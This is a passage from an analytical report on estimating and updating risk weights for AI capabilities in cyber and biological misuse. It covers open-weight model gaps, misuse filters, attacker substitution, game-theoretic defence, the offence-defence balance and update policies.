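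The same improvement can therefore have a different weight in different models. Ten more points on the hard task add no risk in the closed model as long as its filter holds, but they count in full in the downloadable model. Full weight is too high for attackers who don't know which model to use or can't afford to run a large one themselves. A filter on the best-known model still reduces the risk from these attackers.

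### How far behind downloadable models are

Downloadable models are usually called open-weight models, where "weights" means the numbers inside the model, not risk weights. On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models in general ability, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

Open-weight models seem to be further behind closed models in hacking than in general ability. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Barry's employer, the research group Epoch AI, had found an average gap in general ability of four months in the first part of 2026.

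The British government's AI Security Institute tested an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the model four months behind the frontier on short hacking tasks and almost seven months behind on long simulated attacks. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI, the institute's American counterpart, also found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability matched that of a closed model released four months earlier. The later figure of six to seven months doesn't necessarily mean the gap has widened again, because Barry used a different measure.

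Some downloadable models already have dangerous skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Filters on closed models can no longer do much to lower that skill's weight. Downloadable models can also be cheaper, which may lead to more attempts. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with the closed models in its comparison.

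The gap between closed and downloadable models limits how long a closed model's safeguards can hold down the weight of a new capability. If safeguards keep exposure at 0.1 for six and a half months, until a downloadable model has the same capability, and exposure then rises to 1, the average over the year is about 0.51. If exposure instead rises to 2, the figure that Anterola and colleagues use for downloadable models, the average is 0.97, almost the same as if the closed model had been open to everyone all year. The safeguards would still have given defenders half a year to prepare. A particular skill could also take much less or much more time to spread than the average gap.

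### Weights with and without safeguards

An analyst can estimate risk weights with the safeguards in place or as if there were none. The case for including them is that expected harm depends on what people can do with a model. If two models are equally capable and only one has good filters, an analyst who ignores the filters would rate them as equally dangerous and give the developer of the safer model no credit for its work.

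One argument for leaving safeguards out of the weights is that they may not last. A developer can loosen a filter, a thief can copy the model, or determined users can get around the safeguards, as Murray and colleagues expected in their cyber models. A weight that assumed strong protection would then be far too low. Developers also need to know how dangerous a new model would be without safeguards to decide how much protection it needs. And if developers estimate the weights themselves, they have a reason to overstate how well their own safeguards work.

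An analyst should count a misuse filter in either the risk weight or the capability score, but not both. Suppose a model completes 80% of a set of harmful tasks without its filter and 20% with it. If the weight already includes this fourfold reduction, the analyst should use the 80% score. Using the 20% score would count the filter twice and reduce the estimated risk by a factor of sixteen instead of four.

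It is probably best to estimate the weights without safeguards and publish a separate exposure factor for each pathway and release condition. Readers could then see how much a low risk figure depends on the safeguards, and replace a guess with a measurement when one becomes available. For a downloadable model, the weights with and without safeguards would be nearly the same, since few safeguards survive release. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering the training data holds up better than most other methods, but that protections for such models are still immature.

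Releasing a model for download also changes how long its risk weights must hold. The developer of a closed model can improve its filters next month or withdraw the model, so its risk weights need to hold only until the next review. Nobody can recall a downloadable model, and someone may still be using it years later against whatever defences exist then.

Changes in expected harm over time can reverse which of two capabilities has the higher weight. Suppose an extra point of skill at writing exploits adds $10 million of expected harm this year, and better patching halves that figure every year. Suppose also that an extra point in biology adds $4 million this year, and that this figure grows by $1 million a year as laboratory automation removes practical obstacles. Exploit writing has the higher weight this year, but over five years it adds about $19 million and biology adds $30 million.

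These totals may be too high, because a model adds little harm once someone releases a better one. If a rival would have released an equally capable model three months later, a release only brings the harm forward by three months. But if every developer made that argument, none of them would count the harm in the years that follow.

Any protection a downloadable model needs has to be in place before its release. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3 to finish its safety work. The White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of some closed models, but The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported in August 2026 that the scheme did not yet appear to cover open ones.

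## How attackers respond, and capabilities that help both sides

Most of the examples so far assume that attackers don't change their behaviour when a defence improves. Real attackers often substitute another route, target or tool. A skill's weight depends on how many attackers use it, so an analyst who assumes fixed behaviour can get the weight badly wrong even after measuring the defence perfectly. Substitution adds to the rise in a fallback's weight that happens even if nobody changes plans.

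Suppose criminals make 1,000 attacks a year. In 800 they email an infected attachment, which works 10% of the time. In the other 200 they try to log in with a stolen password, which works 8% of the time. Email providers then introduce a filter that blocks 80% of the attachments that would have worked, however well made they are. The weights in the table are the extra successful attacks per year from one more percentage point of skill, measured without the filter.

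| | Successful attacks | Weight of attachments | Weight of passwords | Passwords' relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the filter | 96 | 8 | 2 | 20% |
| After, if nobody switches | 32 | 1.6 | 2 | 56% |
| After, if 600 attacks switch to passwords | 68 | 0.4 | 8 | 95% |

If 600 attacks switch, an analyst who expected none to switch would give password theft a quarter of its true weight. The analyst would also expect the filter to prevent 64 successful attacks a year, when it would actually prevent 28.

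### Metal detectors and Office macros

The classic evidence of substitution comes from American airports, which installed metal detectors in 1973. The economist William Landes found in a 1978 study that hijackings then fell sharply. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) examined what happened to other kinds of attack. They took quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988, used recent counts of each kind to predict the others, and tested whether the counts shifted when a new policy began. After the metal detectors were installed, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell, but kidnappings, assassinations and hostage sieges rose.

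In the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders compares terrorist groups to businesses with scarce resources. If one type of attack starts to require more resources, they do more of a similar type. But he and Sandler also found that some types of attack rise and fall together, so a defence against one type can also reduce another. An analyst therefore can't assume that every blocked attack will be replaced by another.

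The evidence on whether attackers switch to other kinds of attack is better than the evidence on how much they switch. Public Safety Canada, a government department, summarises a systematic review that found almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures. According to the review, metal detectors reduce hijackings but may lead terrorists to switch to other attacks. Kidnappings rose in the 1970s, but this could have had causes other than metal detectors.

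A more recent case has better data. A macro is a small program inside an Office document. Criminals used to email a spreadsheet and persuade the victim to switch on its macro, which then installed malicious software. In October 2021 and February 2022, Microsoft announced that it would start to block macros by default. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022), from a company that sells email security, tracked what criminals sent instead. It gives these changes in the number of email campaigns between October 2021 and June 2022:

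| Type of file | Change |
|---|---|
| Documents with macros | Down about 66% |
| Container files and Windows shortcuts together | Up nearly 175% |
| ISO files (one kind of container) | Up more than 150% |
| Windows shortcuts | Up 1,675% |

A container is a file that holds other files, like a ZIP archive. Readers can't tell from the percentages whether the total number of campaigns fell, because the report's text doesn't give the starting numbers. The growth in container and shortcut campaigns would fully replace the lost macro campaigns only if there had been about 38 container and shortcut campaigns for every 100 macro campaigns at the start. The data also depend heavily on a few large groups. One, which spread the Emotet malware, caused a temporary spike in one type of macro in March 2022.

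Attackers began to switch away from macros when Microsoft announced it would block them, before the block had reached most users. An analyst who waited for the block to take effect before updating the risk weights would have been late. Some attackers kept using macros and got round the block by sending the document inside a container file. Windows marked the container as a download from the internet but not the document inside it, so the victim could still switch on the macro.

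Even specialists found it hard to predict which methods attackers would switch to. Proofpoint's researchers first expected criminals to favour XLL files, which add functions to Excel, but saw only a slight increase in their use. By 2023, according to Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way*, criminals who break in through email had replaced predictable methods with ones that change rapidly, largely because of the macro block.

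The risk weight of AI help with writing macros probably fell during this period, but the weight of help with writing convincing emails probably didn't, because attackers still needed victims to open the attached file, whatever its type. Risk weights are therefore more reliable for skills used in many attack routes than for skills used in only one.

### Can experts put a probability on an attacker's choice?

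Terrorism researchers have argued about how to include such reactions in risk estimates. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed a model that ranked 28 biological agents by the risk of a terrorist attack. The model was an event tree, a branching diagram with a probability on each branch. Engineers use event trees to study nuclear reactor accidents, where a branch might be a pump failure. In the DHS model some branches were decisions by terrorists, and experts supplied probabilities for those too.

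The US National Research Council (2008) reviewed the model and advised the department not to use it until it had fixed the flaws. Some were mathematical errors. The council's more basic objection was that the model treated terrorists' decisions as chance events, so the probability that they would choose a given attack did not depend on how many people it would kill or on what defences they could see. The council argued that this probability "should be an output of analysis, not an input".

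The council also criticised DHS for publishing only relative risks, which hid how large the risks were. Relative weights have the same drawback. In the attachment example, passwords account for 95% of the weights after the switch, but readers can't tell from that figure that successful attacks fell by 29%.

In 2010, Ezell and colleagues defended the use of probabilities to assess terrorism risk. They argued that every probability, whether of an earthquake or a terrorist attack, depends on what the analyst knows, and that expected damage is a useful first indicator of risk. Defenders of this approach include decision trees among its tools and accept that game theory can help with intelligent opponents.

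Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that attackers act on what they know, which may differ from what the analyst knows. In their main example, attackers can carry out only one of two attacks. Attack A works 30% of the time and attack B works 60% of the time, and either would kill a million people if it worked. An analyst would expect the attackers to choose B and would spend the whole defence budget on protecting against it, which would reduce B's death toll to 100,000.

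Now suppose the attackers can find out in advance whether B will work. They choose B in the 60% of cases where it will, and fall back on A in the other 40%. Protecting only B then saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the budget, which cuts the deaths from either attack to 200,000, saves 576,000. The weights also change. A small increase in A's chance of success would add no deaths if attackers always chose B, but if they can test B first and there are no new defences, each extra percentage point adds an expected 4,000 deaths.

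Past success rates can also mislead. Brown and Cox give an invented record of attacks by elite and ordinary attackers:

| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works about twice as well as A for both groups, and looks weaker in the bottom row only because ordinary attackers made nearly all the attempts at B. A defender who sees only that row would conclude that A is more dangerous and strengthen the defences against it. If the new defences pushed elite attackers towards B, their success rate would rise.

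An estimate of which attacks are likely can become wrong once attackers learn of it. If terrorists learn which attacks the government ranks as most likely, they may avoid those attacks because they expect strong defences. Published risk weights could have the same effect by showing attackers which skills defenders consider unimportant.

Ezell and colleagues suggested that intelligence analysts could account for terrorists' knowledge when estimating probabilities. Brown and Cox replied that this may be worse than useless if the terrorists know things the analysts don't. They recommended listing all the probabilities that fit the known facts and choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case loss. An analyst could apply this to risk weights by calculating a weight for each plausible pattern of attacker behaviour and publishing the range.

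The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The National Research Council also considered probability theory suitable for the task, and its proposals use probabilities for chance events. An expert's estimate of what attackers will do may be good enough while defences stay the same, but it becomes a problem if an analyst keeps using it after a new defence has given attackers a reason to change their plans.

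### A leader-follower game

Analysts can use a leader-follower game to calculate attackers' choices instead of guessing them. In this kind of game, one side commits to a plan, and the other sees it and responds. According to *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023), modern theoretical work on counter-terrorism usually has this form, with the government as leader and the terrorists as followers.

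In an invented example, a company has 20 security staff. Each one lowers attackers' chance of success on the route they guard by one percentage point. Without staff, exploiting software flaws works 40% of the time and using stolen passwords 30%. Attackers can see where the staff are and take the route more likely to work. The weights below are the percentage points that one more point of skill adds to attackers' chance of success.

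| Staff on flaws / passwords | Chance by flaws | Chance by passwords | Attackers choose | Weight of flaws | Weight of passwords |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 | 40% | 30% | Flaws | 1 | 0 |
| 20 / 0 | 20% | 30% | Passwords | 0 | 1 |
| 15 / 5 | 25% | 25% | Either | 1 | 1 |

A manager who assumed that attackers would keep exploiting flaws would assign all 20 staff to defending against that and expect 20% of attacks to succeed. Attackers would switch to passwords and succeed 30% of the time. The best plan is to make both routes equally hard, so that attackers succeed 25% of the time whichever they choose.

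In that case, an AI model that adds a point to either skill alone raises attackers' chance of success by one point, because they all move to the better route. A model that adds a point to both skills also raises it by one point, so the two skills' weights can't be added together.

If the company can move its staff again, both weights fall by half. Suppose AI raises the success rate of exploiting flaws by two percentage points. If the company then moves one person from passwords to flaws, both routes work 26% of the time, and attackers gain one point instead of two. A weight therefore depends on how attackers respond and on whether defenders have time to react.

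*Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the National Research Council's 2008 review, proposes a three-stage model. First, the government makes investments too large to hide, such as buying 100 million doses of a vaccine. Terrorists see these investments and choose the attack that would do the most damage. The government then limits the damage with what it has already bought.

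To use such a game, an analyst has to know what attackers want, which routes they know about, what they can see of the defences, and how hard it is for them to switch. Analysts rarely know these things. The three-stage model assumes that terrorists want to cause as much damage as possible. The council thought this assumption fitted al-Qaeda, but a ransomware gang wants money and may attack a small company that pays quickly rather than a hospital whose closure would do more harm.

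The council points out that if attackers want something other than to cause the most damage, the true damage will be lower than the model predicts. This makes the estimate of total risk cautious, but not the capability weights. If the model assumes that every attacker takes the most damaging route, it gives too little weight to the skills attackers use on other routes.

Analysts can get some of the missing information from red-teaming, in which people play the attackers and choose their own methods. The council describes it as a fairly cheap way to find out what planners have overlooked, although it doesn't directly show how to divide a budget. A red team could use an AI model to try to get past a new defence, and an analyst could record which routes the team gave up and which it turned to.

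*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) applies game theory to the release of AI models, with the AI company as the leader, the player who moves first. The company chooses who gets a new model first and how large a head start they have. Even if it gives attackers and defenders the same model on the same day, attackers have an advantage, because once they find a flaw they only have to build an exploit and strike.

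### The offence-defence balance

Some capabilities help both attackers and defenders. An AI model that finds flaws in software is useful to a thief and to the company that wrote the software. Whether it raises or lowers harm depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how easy attacking is compared with defending. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how this balance changes if both sides invest more, and finds that growing investment often favours attackers at first and defenders later.

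A border wall shows why. A wall along half the border achieves little, because an invader goes round it. A wall along the whole border is much more than twice as useful. In their model of software, a program contains N flaws, attackers find A of them, and defenders find and remove D. If each side searches at random, the number left for attackers to use is:

usable flaws = A × (1 − D/N)

The first two columns of the table apply this to a program with 100 flaws when both sides find the same number. The third assumes instead that defenders fix only 12% of the flaws they find, which matches Anthropic's November tally for open-source software.

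| Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | Usable flaws if defenders fix 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 50 | 25 | 47 |
| 80 | 16 | 72 |
| 100 | 0 | 88 |

Under this formula, better tools eventually help defenders only if defenders fix more than half of the flaws they find. If defenders fix everything they find, better tools help attackers until each side finds half the flaws, and help defenders after that. If they fix only 12%, better tools help attackers however many flaws each side finds.

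Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce the pattern:

- Full protection of any one point stops attacks there. In the software case, a flaw that defenders have found is no longer a zero-day.
- With enough investment, defenders can fully protect every point.
- At some lower level of investment, attackers can find points that defenders have left exposed.
- The whole attack fails if it fails at every point, and does real damage if it succeeds at even one.

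The second condition, which they call defensive saturation, is the hardest to meet. They doubt that a warship could meet it against missiles, because interceptors sometimes miss and only so many can fly at once without getting in each other's way. If both sides double their missiles, about twice as many get through.

The software model also makes some strong assumptions. It has a single round, and nobody adds new flaws during the search. It also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, but their automated tools may tend to find the same flaws, which would help defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected the pattern to hold in more realistic versions, though they had not studied versions with several rounds in depth.

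The security researcher Eric Rescorla had argued that attackers rarely find the same flaws as defenders, so fixing the flaws defenders find leaves attackers with most of theirs. Garfinkel and Dafoe agree that this holds when both sides find only a small share of the flaws, but think it stops holding once defenders can find most of the flaws, provided they find them faster than programmers introduce new ones.

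### Recent work on AI and cyberattacks

That condition is now the main point of disagreement. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (2025) argues that the number of possible attacks keeps growing even as defences improve, which gives attackers a lasting advantage. If that is right, defenders will never reach saturation.

Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, model flaws as a queue instead of a fixed stock. New flaws keep arriving, and each one leaves the queue when someone patches or exploits it. Suppose 100 flaws appear each year and attackers exploit 10 before a patch is ready. If AI doubles the rates at which flaws appear, get patched and get exploited, attackers exploit 20 flaws a year out of 200, even though neither side has gained on the other. Yun and colleagues find that the number of exploited flaws can rise more than proportionally.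 A longer queue forces defenders to divide the same staff among more flaws and gives attackers more targets.

In tests on more than 4,000 flaws in open-source software, the model closely matched how the backlog had changed over time. In a simulation with the same data, a system that learned where to direct repair work cut the average number of open flaws by more than 90% without a larger budget. Volunteers may not be able to move between projects so freely, but the result suggests that defenders could considerably lower the risk weight of exploit skills by prioritizing repairs better.

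*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) adds that a flaw can attract more attackers the longer it stays open. If the number of attackers doubled every 10 days, a flaw open for 43 days would end up with about 20 times as many as it started with, compared with 1.4 times as many for a flaw open for five days. The paper treats discovery and patching as separate bottlenecks and concludes that defenders' AI has to improve both to stay ahead.

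Cost matters as well as speed. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that AI agents will help attackers more than defenders, because an attacker can tolerate many failures if each attempt is cheap. This argument applies best to mass crime and less well to espionage, where a spy who gets caught after one failed attempt can't simply try again.

Attackers and defenders appear more evenly matched in direct contests between AI agents. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports 23 contests in which defending agents patched 54.3% of the flaws, while attacking agents got into 28.3% of the systems. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the defenders also had to keep services running and prevent every intrusion. The paper describes this as an equilibrium, but with only 23 contests, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the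 sides are equal. The contests also leave out delays that defenders can face in practice, such as waiting for a hospital to approve a patch.

The balance may be worst for organisations like that hospital. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) draws on the political scientist Rebecca Slayton, who argues that the balance depends on the cost of building and managing a capable organisation. Some can afford this more easily than others, so well-resourced defenders may gain from AI while the rest fall further behind.

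### Net weights

The risk weights so far have counted mainly the harm that a capability adds by helping attackers. A net weight also subtracts the harm it prevents by helping defenders:

net weight = harm added through attackers − harm prevented through defenders

Both terms refer to the same small rise in the capability. If defenders gain more than attackers, the net weight is negative, and improving the capability makes people safer.

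Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula can be used to calculate both terms. Suppose attackers find 30 of 100 flaws and defenders find and fix 50. If attackers find one more, they gain 0.5 usable flaws on average, because defenders have already fixed half. If defenders find and fix one more, attackers lose 0.3 on average. A model that helps each side find one more flaw therefore has a net weight of +0.2. If attackers instead find 50 and defenders find and fix 70, the two terms become 0.3 and 0.5, and the net weight is −0.2.

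The sign also depends on how many flaws defenders fix. If they fix only 12% of the 70 they find, the second result changes from −0.2 to about +0.86. The same improvement in an AI model could therefore make a bank safer and a small school less safe.

Net weights also depend on who has access. If only vetted defenders can use a model, attackers gain almost nothing from it and the net weight of finding flaws is probably negative. If anyone can download it, the net weight depends on which side makes better use of it.

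Some capabilities help one side much more than the other. A model that writes convincing scam messages does little for defenders except help them train their staff. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. The report also warns that work on defensive AI can speed up the development of attackers' tools, so an analyst shouldn't assume that a capability has a negative net weight just because its developers meant it for defence.

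Relative weights can be useless for comparison when some net weights are negative. Suppose finding flaws has a net weight of −15 and writing scam messages has one of +18. The weights sum to 3, so their relative weights are −500% and +600%. It would be better to publish the harm added and the harm prevented separately, and use relative weights only for the harm added.

### How defensive AI changes the cybercrime estimate

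The $67.9 billion cybercrime estimate from Anterola and colleagues leaves out AI's help to defenders. To show how much that help can matter, they test what would happen if defensive AI removed part of the harm from common crimes such as phishing but did not affect more skilled attacks.

| Common crime removed | Harm from common crime | Harm from skilled attacks | Total | Skilled attacks' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
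| 0% | $49.65 billion | $18.25 billion | $67.9 billion | 27% |
| 25% | $37.2 billion | $18.25 billion | $55.5 billion | 33% |
| 50% | $24.8 billion | $18.25 billion | $43.1 billion | 42% |
| 75% | $12.4 billion | $18.25 billion | $30.7 billion | 60% |

If the reduction applies evenly, a skill that helps only with phishing loses 75% of its weight in the last row, while one that helps only with breaking into large companies keeps all of it.

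These inputs are assumptions, and the four percentages are meant to test the result, not predict it. Anterola and colleagues apply the reduction to common crime because they believe defensive AI is most advanced there. Large email providers, for example, can see patterns across millions of messages that no single criminal can see. But the researchers describe this view as their own judgement and cite no measurement for it.

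The calculation also can't produce a net harm below zero, because it assumes defensive AI can remove only the harm that AI added. Defensive AI could also prevent cybercrime that doesn't involve AI. Anterola and colleagues estimate that cybercrime without AI costs about $500 billion a year, and the added harm brings the total to about $568 billion. If defensive AI prevented 12% of that total, AI would have no net effect on the cost of cybercrime. The 12% doesn't depend on the $500 billion estimate, which is very uncertain, because the added harm is proportional to it.

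Finally, the table doesn't count harm from criminals who switch to other attacks after defensive AI stops them. In the last row, defensive AI removes $37.2 billion of harm. If a fifth of that were replaced by harm from skilled attacks, the total would be $38.1 billion instead of $30.7 billion, and skilled attacks would account for 67% of it. Most phishers can't break into a large company's network today, so the amount replaced depends partly on whether AI teaches them how. The risk weight of a capability that did so would rise as defences against phishing improved.

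## Whether weights must be re-estimated continually

Risk weights depend on defences, and defences change, so it may seem obvious that analysts should keep re-estimating the weights. The full argument has four premises:

1. A capability's risk weight depends on the defences in place.
2. Those defences change materially while people are still using the weights.
3. The changes are large enough to alter a ranking or a decision.
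4. New estimates are accurate enough to be better than the old ones.

Therefore, analysts should re-estimate the weights continually.

The fourth premise is the weakest, because most risk weights rest on expert judgements that nobody has checked against real events. Even if all four premises are true, they justify re-estimating the weights continually only if each update takes little effort.

### Do weights change enough to matter?

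The first premise is true almost by definition, because defences affect the chance that an attack succeeds. An analyst who leaves a developer's own safeguards out of the weights still has to account for patching and DNA screening.

How quickly risk weights go out of date depends on the field. Criminals began to abandon Office macros within months of Microsoft's announcement that it would block them by default, and downloadable models have recently matched the hacking skills of closed ones after about half a year, so year-old weights for cyber capabilities are probably out of date. DNA screening rules change more slowly, as the 18-month wait for NSTM-6 showed.

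Jakub Krys, a co-author of SaferAI's risk models, has called their static nature "probably the biggest drawback for now", since nobody is sure what would change after the first attack of a given kind. Running the models more often, such as every month, would only partly solve this. The inputs would be current, but the models still wouldn't predict how attackers and defenders react to each other between runs.

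An analyst can test the third premise without a new study by calculating how much a weight would have to change to alter the decision. Suppose AI model A scores 10 points higher than model B at writing exploits, and B scores 20 points higher at giving laboratory advice in biology. A adds more harm if the weight per point for exploit writing is more than twice the weight for biology. If it is five times the biology weight, it would have to fall by 60% to reverse the ranking, so a small improvement in patching wouldn't justify a new study. If it is 2.2 times the biology weight, a fall of about 9% would be enough.

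If a 9% change can reverse a ranking, the ranking was never reliable, because the error in the original estimates is almost certainly larger than 9%. The decisions most sensitive to drift are also the most sensitive to errors in the new estimate.

### Is a new estimate better than the old one?

Expert estimates are slow to produce. Murray and colleagues report that one risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the relevant field. SaferAI says its ransomware study took about eight weeks and cost about $10,000.

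Nobody knows how accurate the results are. Murray and colleagues compared different estimation methods, but concede that two methods can agree and both be wrong. They suggest predicting the results of uplift studies before anyone runs them. These studies measure how much better people do a task with AI help. Another option is to check the models against data on real attacks. One of their models predicts that ransomware groups will each carry out many more attacks once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench, and security companies should be able to detect so large a rise. The cause would still be hard to establish, because AI systems and attack patterns are changing at the same time.

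Random error alone can make a risk weight appear to drift. Errors in risk weights tend to be multiplicative, so a logarithmic scale suits them. Suppose each estimate has a variance of 0.05 in base-10 logarithms, so that it is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.7. Two independent estimates of the same weight would then differ by more than a factor of two about a third of the time, even if nothing in the world had changed.

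SaferAI's actual uncertainty is much larger. The 90% range for its ransomware scenario corresponds to a variance of nearly 0.5. Relative weights within that scenario are probably more certain, because a mistake about the number of criminal groups affects every step equally and cancels out.

An analyst doesn't have to choose between the old estimate and the new one. The better approach is to blend them, giving more influence to the more precise one:

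share of the way to move = V(old) / (V(old) + V(new))

V is the variance of each estimate, and V(old) includes the uncertainty that drift has added since the analyst made the old estimate. The table shows the result when the old weight is 8 and the new estimate is 2.

| Variance of old estimate | Variance of new estimate | Share of the way to move | Blended weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 50% | 4.0 |
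| 0.05 | 0.45 | 10% | 7.0 |
| 0.45 | 0.05 | 90% | 2.3 |

If the old and new estimates have equal variances, the weight should move halfway to the new estimate. On a logarithmic scale, halfway from 8 to 2 is 4. If drift adds 0.01 to the old estimate's variance each month, that variance rises from 0.05 to 0.10 after five months, and a new estimate with a variance of 0.05 should then move the weight two thirds of the way.

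Blending the old and new estimates makes the fourth premise easier to satisfy, because the new estimate only has to add some independent information rather than be better than the old one. But if the same experts make the same mistaken assumption both times, the blend will contain it too. After a sudden change, such as the failure of a major defence, the analyst should greatly increase the variance of the old estimate, or the blend will adjust too slowly.

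Simulated experts could make updates much cheaper. When Murray and colleagues gave their language model two benchmarks that measure similar skills, its estimates of AI's effect differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points, which shows that the estimates were consistent but not that they were accurate. They also closely followed those of only one of two groups of human experts. Daily updates from the same model could repeat the same mistake each time.

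A safer way to save effort is to re-estimate fewer numbers. Murray and colleagues don't ask experts how AI affects steps that already succeed more than 85% of the time, because AI could improve them only a little. In the same way, an analyst could skip any weight that recent changes in defences probably haven't affected.

### How often to update

Suppose each update costs C, and the monthly loss from using old weights grows at a steady rate s after each update. If the analyst updates every T months, the updates cost an average of C/T a month. The loss from old weights starts at zero and reaches sT just before the next update, so its average is sT/2. The total is:

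average monthly cost = C/T + sT/2

This is smallest when:

T = √(2C/s)

If an update costs $10,000 and the monthly loss grows by $1,250 each month, the best interval between updates is four months. If drift makes the loss grow four times as fast, the best interval is two months. Continuous updating makes sense only if an update costs almost nothing.

These loss figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to estimate because someone would have to put a price on the bad decisions that old weights cause. But the interval doesn't need to be exact. Updating twice as often as the ideal, or half as often, raises the average cost by only 25%, and an analyst would have to misjudge s by a factor of four to be that far off.

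The rule also leaves out the time an update takes. If a study takes L months, its results are L months old when they arrive, which adds sL to the average monthly cost however often the analyst updates. If the loss grows by $5,000 each month and a study takes two months, the delay costs $10,000 a month, as much as everything else in the formula. Speeding up the study could therefore help more than repeating it more often.

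The weights for some pathways hardly change. DNA screening does little against a state weapons programme, so a new screening law gives little reason to re-estimate the weights for that pathway. The timing rule allows a different interval for each weight. If the loss from leaving a weight out of date grows a sixteenth as fast as it does for another weight, the first needs updating only a quarter as often. Its relative weight can still change when other weights do, but recalculating it takes only arithmetic.

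### Four updating policies

The timing rule works best for weights that drift gradually, but many defences change on a particular day, for example when a law takes effect or someone finds a way round a filter. An analyst can keep the weights fixed or update them on a schedule, after named events, or continuously.

In an invented example, a capability has a weight of 10 in January. A new defence cuts the weight to 4 on 1 May, but the defence fails on 1 October and the weight returns to 10. Each updated estimate takes a month to produce and is perfectly accurate.

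| Policy | Updates in the year | Months with the wrong weight |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0 | 5 |
| Scheduled, with results on 1 July | 1 | 5 |
| Triggered by each change | 2 | 2 |
| Triggered, but nobody notices the failure | 1 | 4 |
| Continuous, with results every month | 12 | 2 |

The scheduled update has no net benefit here, because it makes the weights correct for three months in summer but wrong for three months after the defence fails. Triggered updates do as well as monthly ones with a sixth of the work, if someone notices each change. With realistic errors, monthly updates would also change the weight in months when nothing had happened, and make scores from different dates harder to compare.

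The best policy for most weights is probably to re-estimate them when a trigger occurs, with a scheduled review to catch changes nobody noticed. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI takes this approach to whole risk assessments, though it doesn't mention risk weights. Developers can voluntarily follow the Code to meet their duties under the EU AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), those duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

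The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full the part of the Code that covers the most advanced models. Developers must explain why a model's risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, they must update their report to the EU's AI Office. Other triggers for an update include serious incidents, major changes in how people use the model, and developments that suggest the risk assessment is materially inaccurate. For their most capable models, developers must also provide an updated report at least every six months.

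However, a developer can skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting haven't changed. This leaves a gap, since a weaker defence elsewhere can make an unchanged model more dangerous. The triggers may cover such a case, but only if the developer notices it. The Code also requires a review of each developer's overall safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if safeguards have become materially less effective. Developers could close most of the gap by listing outside defences among the conditions that their explanation depends on.

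### Incentives and failed defences

Frequent updates give a developer more chances to report a favourable risk estimate. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains that the developer of a closed model can assess it with refusal training and monitoring in place, while an assessment of an open-weight model has to consider what a well-resourced user could get from it after further training. This reflects a real difference in access, but it also lets the closed model's developer lower its risk estimate by claiming that its safeguards have improved.

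The developer could gain even without making a false claim, by commissioning several independent estimates and publishing only the lowest. If each estimate has a variance of 0.05, the published weight will typically be about 25% too low with two estimates and about 41% too low with four.

Developers should therefore commit in advance to dates and triggers for updates, and publish every estimate, including those that raise a weight. Outsiders should make the estimates where possible. The Code helps somewhat, because it requires developers to compare a model's risks with safeguards in place against its risks when testers draw out its full capabilities, and to record how and why each report has changed. An analyst would limit the problem further by keeping safeguards out of the weights and publishing a separate exposure factor, since a developer's claims about its own filters would then affect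 only that factor.

Defences can also weaken after an analyst has lowered a weight to account for them. A developer may loosen a filter to please customers, or a government may stop funding tests of DNA suppliers. These changes often attract less attention than the announcement of the defence, so a weight is more likely to stay too low than too high.

One solution is to return every reduced weight to its earlier value unless recent evidence shows that the defence still works. This would be too cautious for a law that is unlikely to be repealed, but reasonable for a misuse filter that a developer can change overnight.

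The analyst can also add a safety margin, as the Code requires when developers decide whether a risk is acceptable. If setting a weight too low is four times as bad as setting it too high by the same factor, the best choice is a value with an 80% chance of being high enough. With a variance of 0.05, that value is about 54% above the central estimate. The margin belongs on the absolute weights because it would cancel out of the relative ones.

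### Severity scores and exploit predictions

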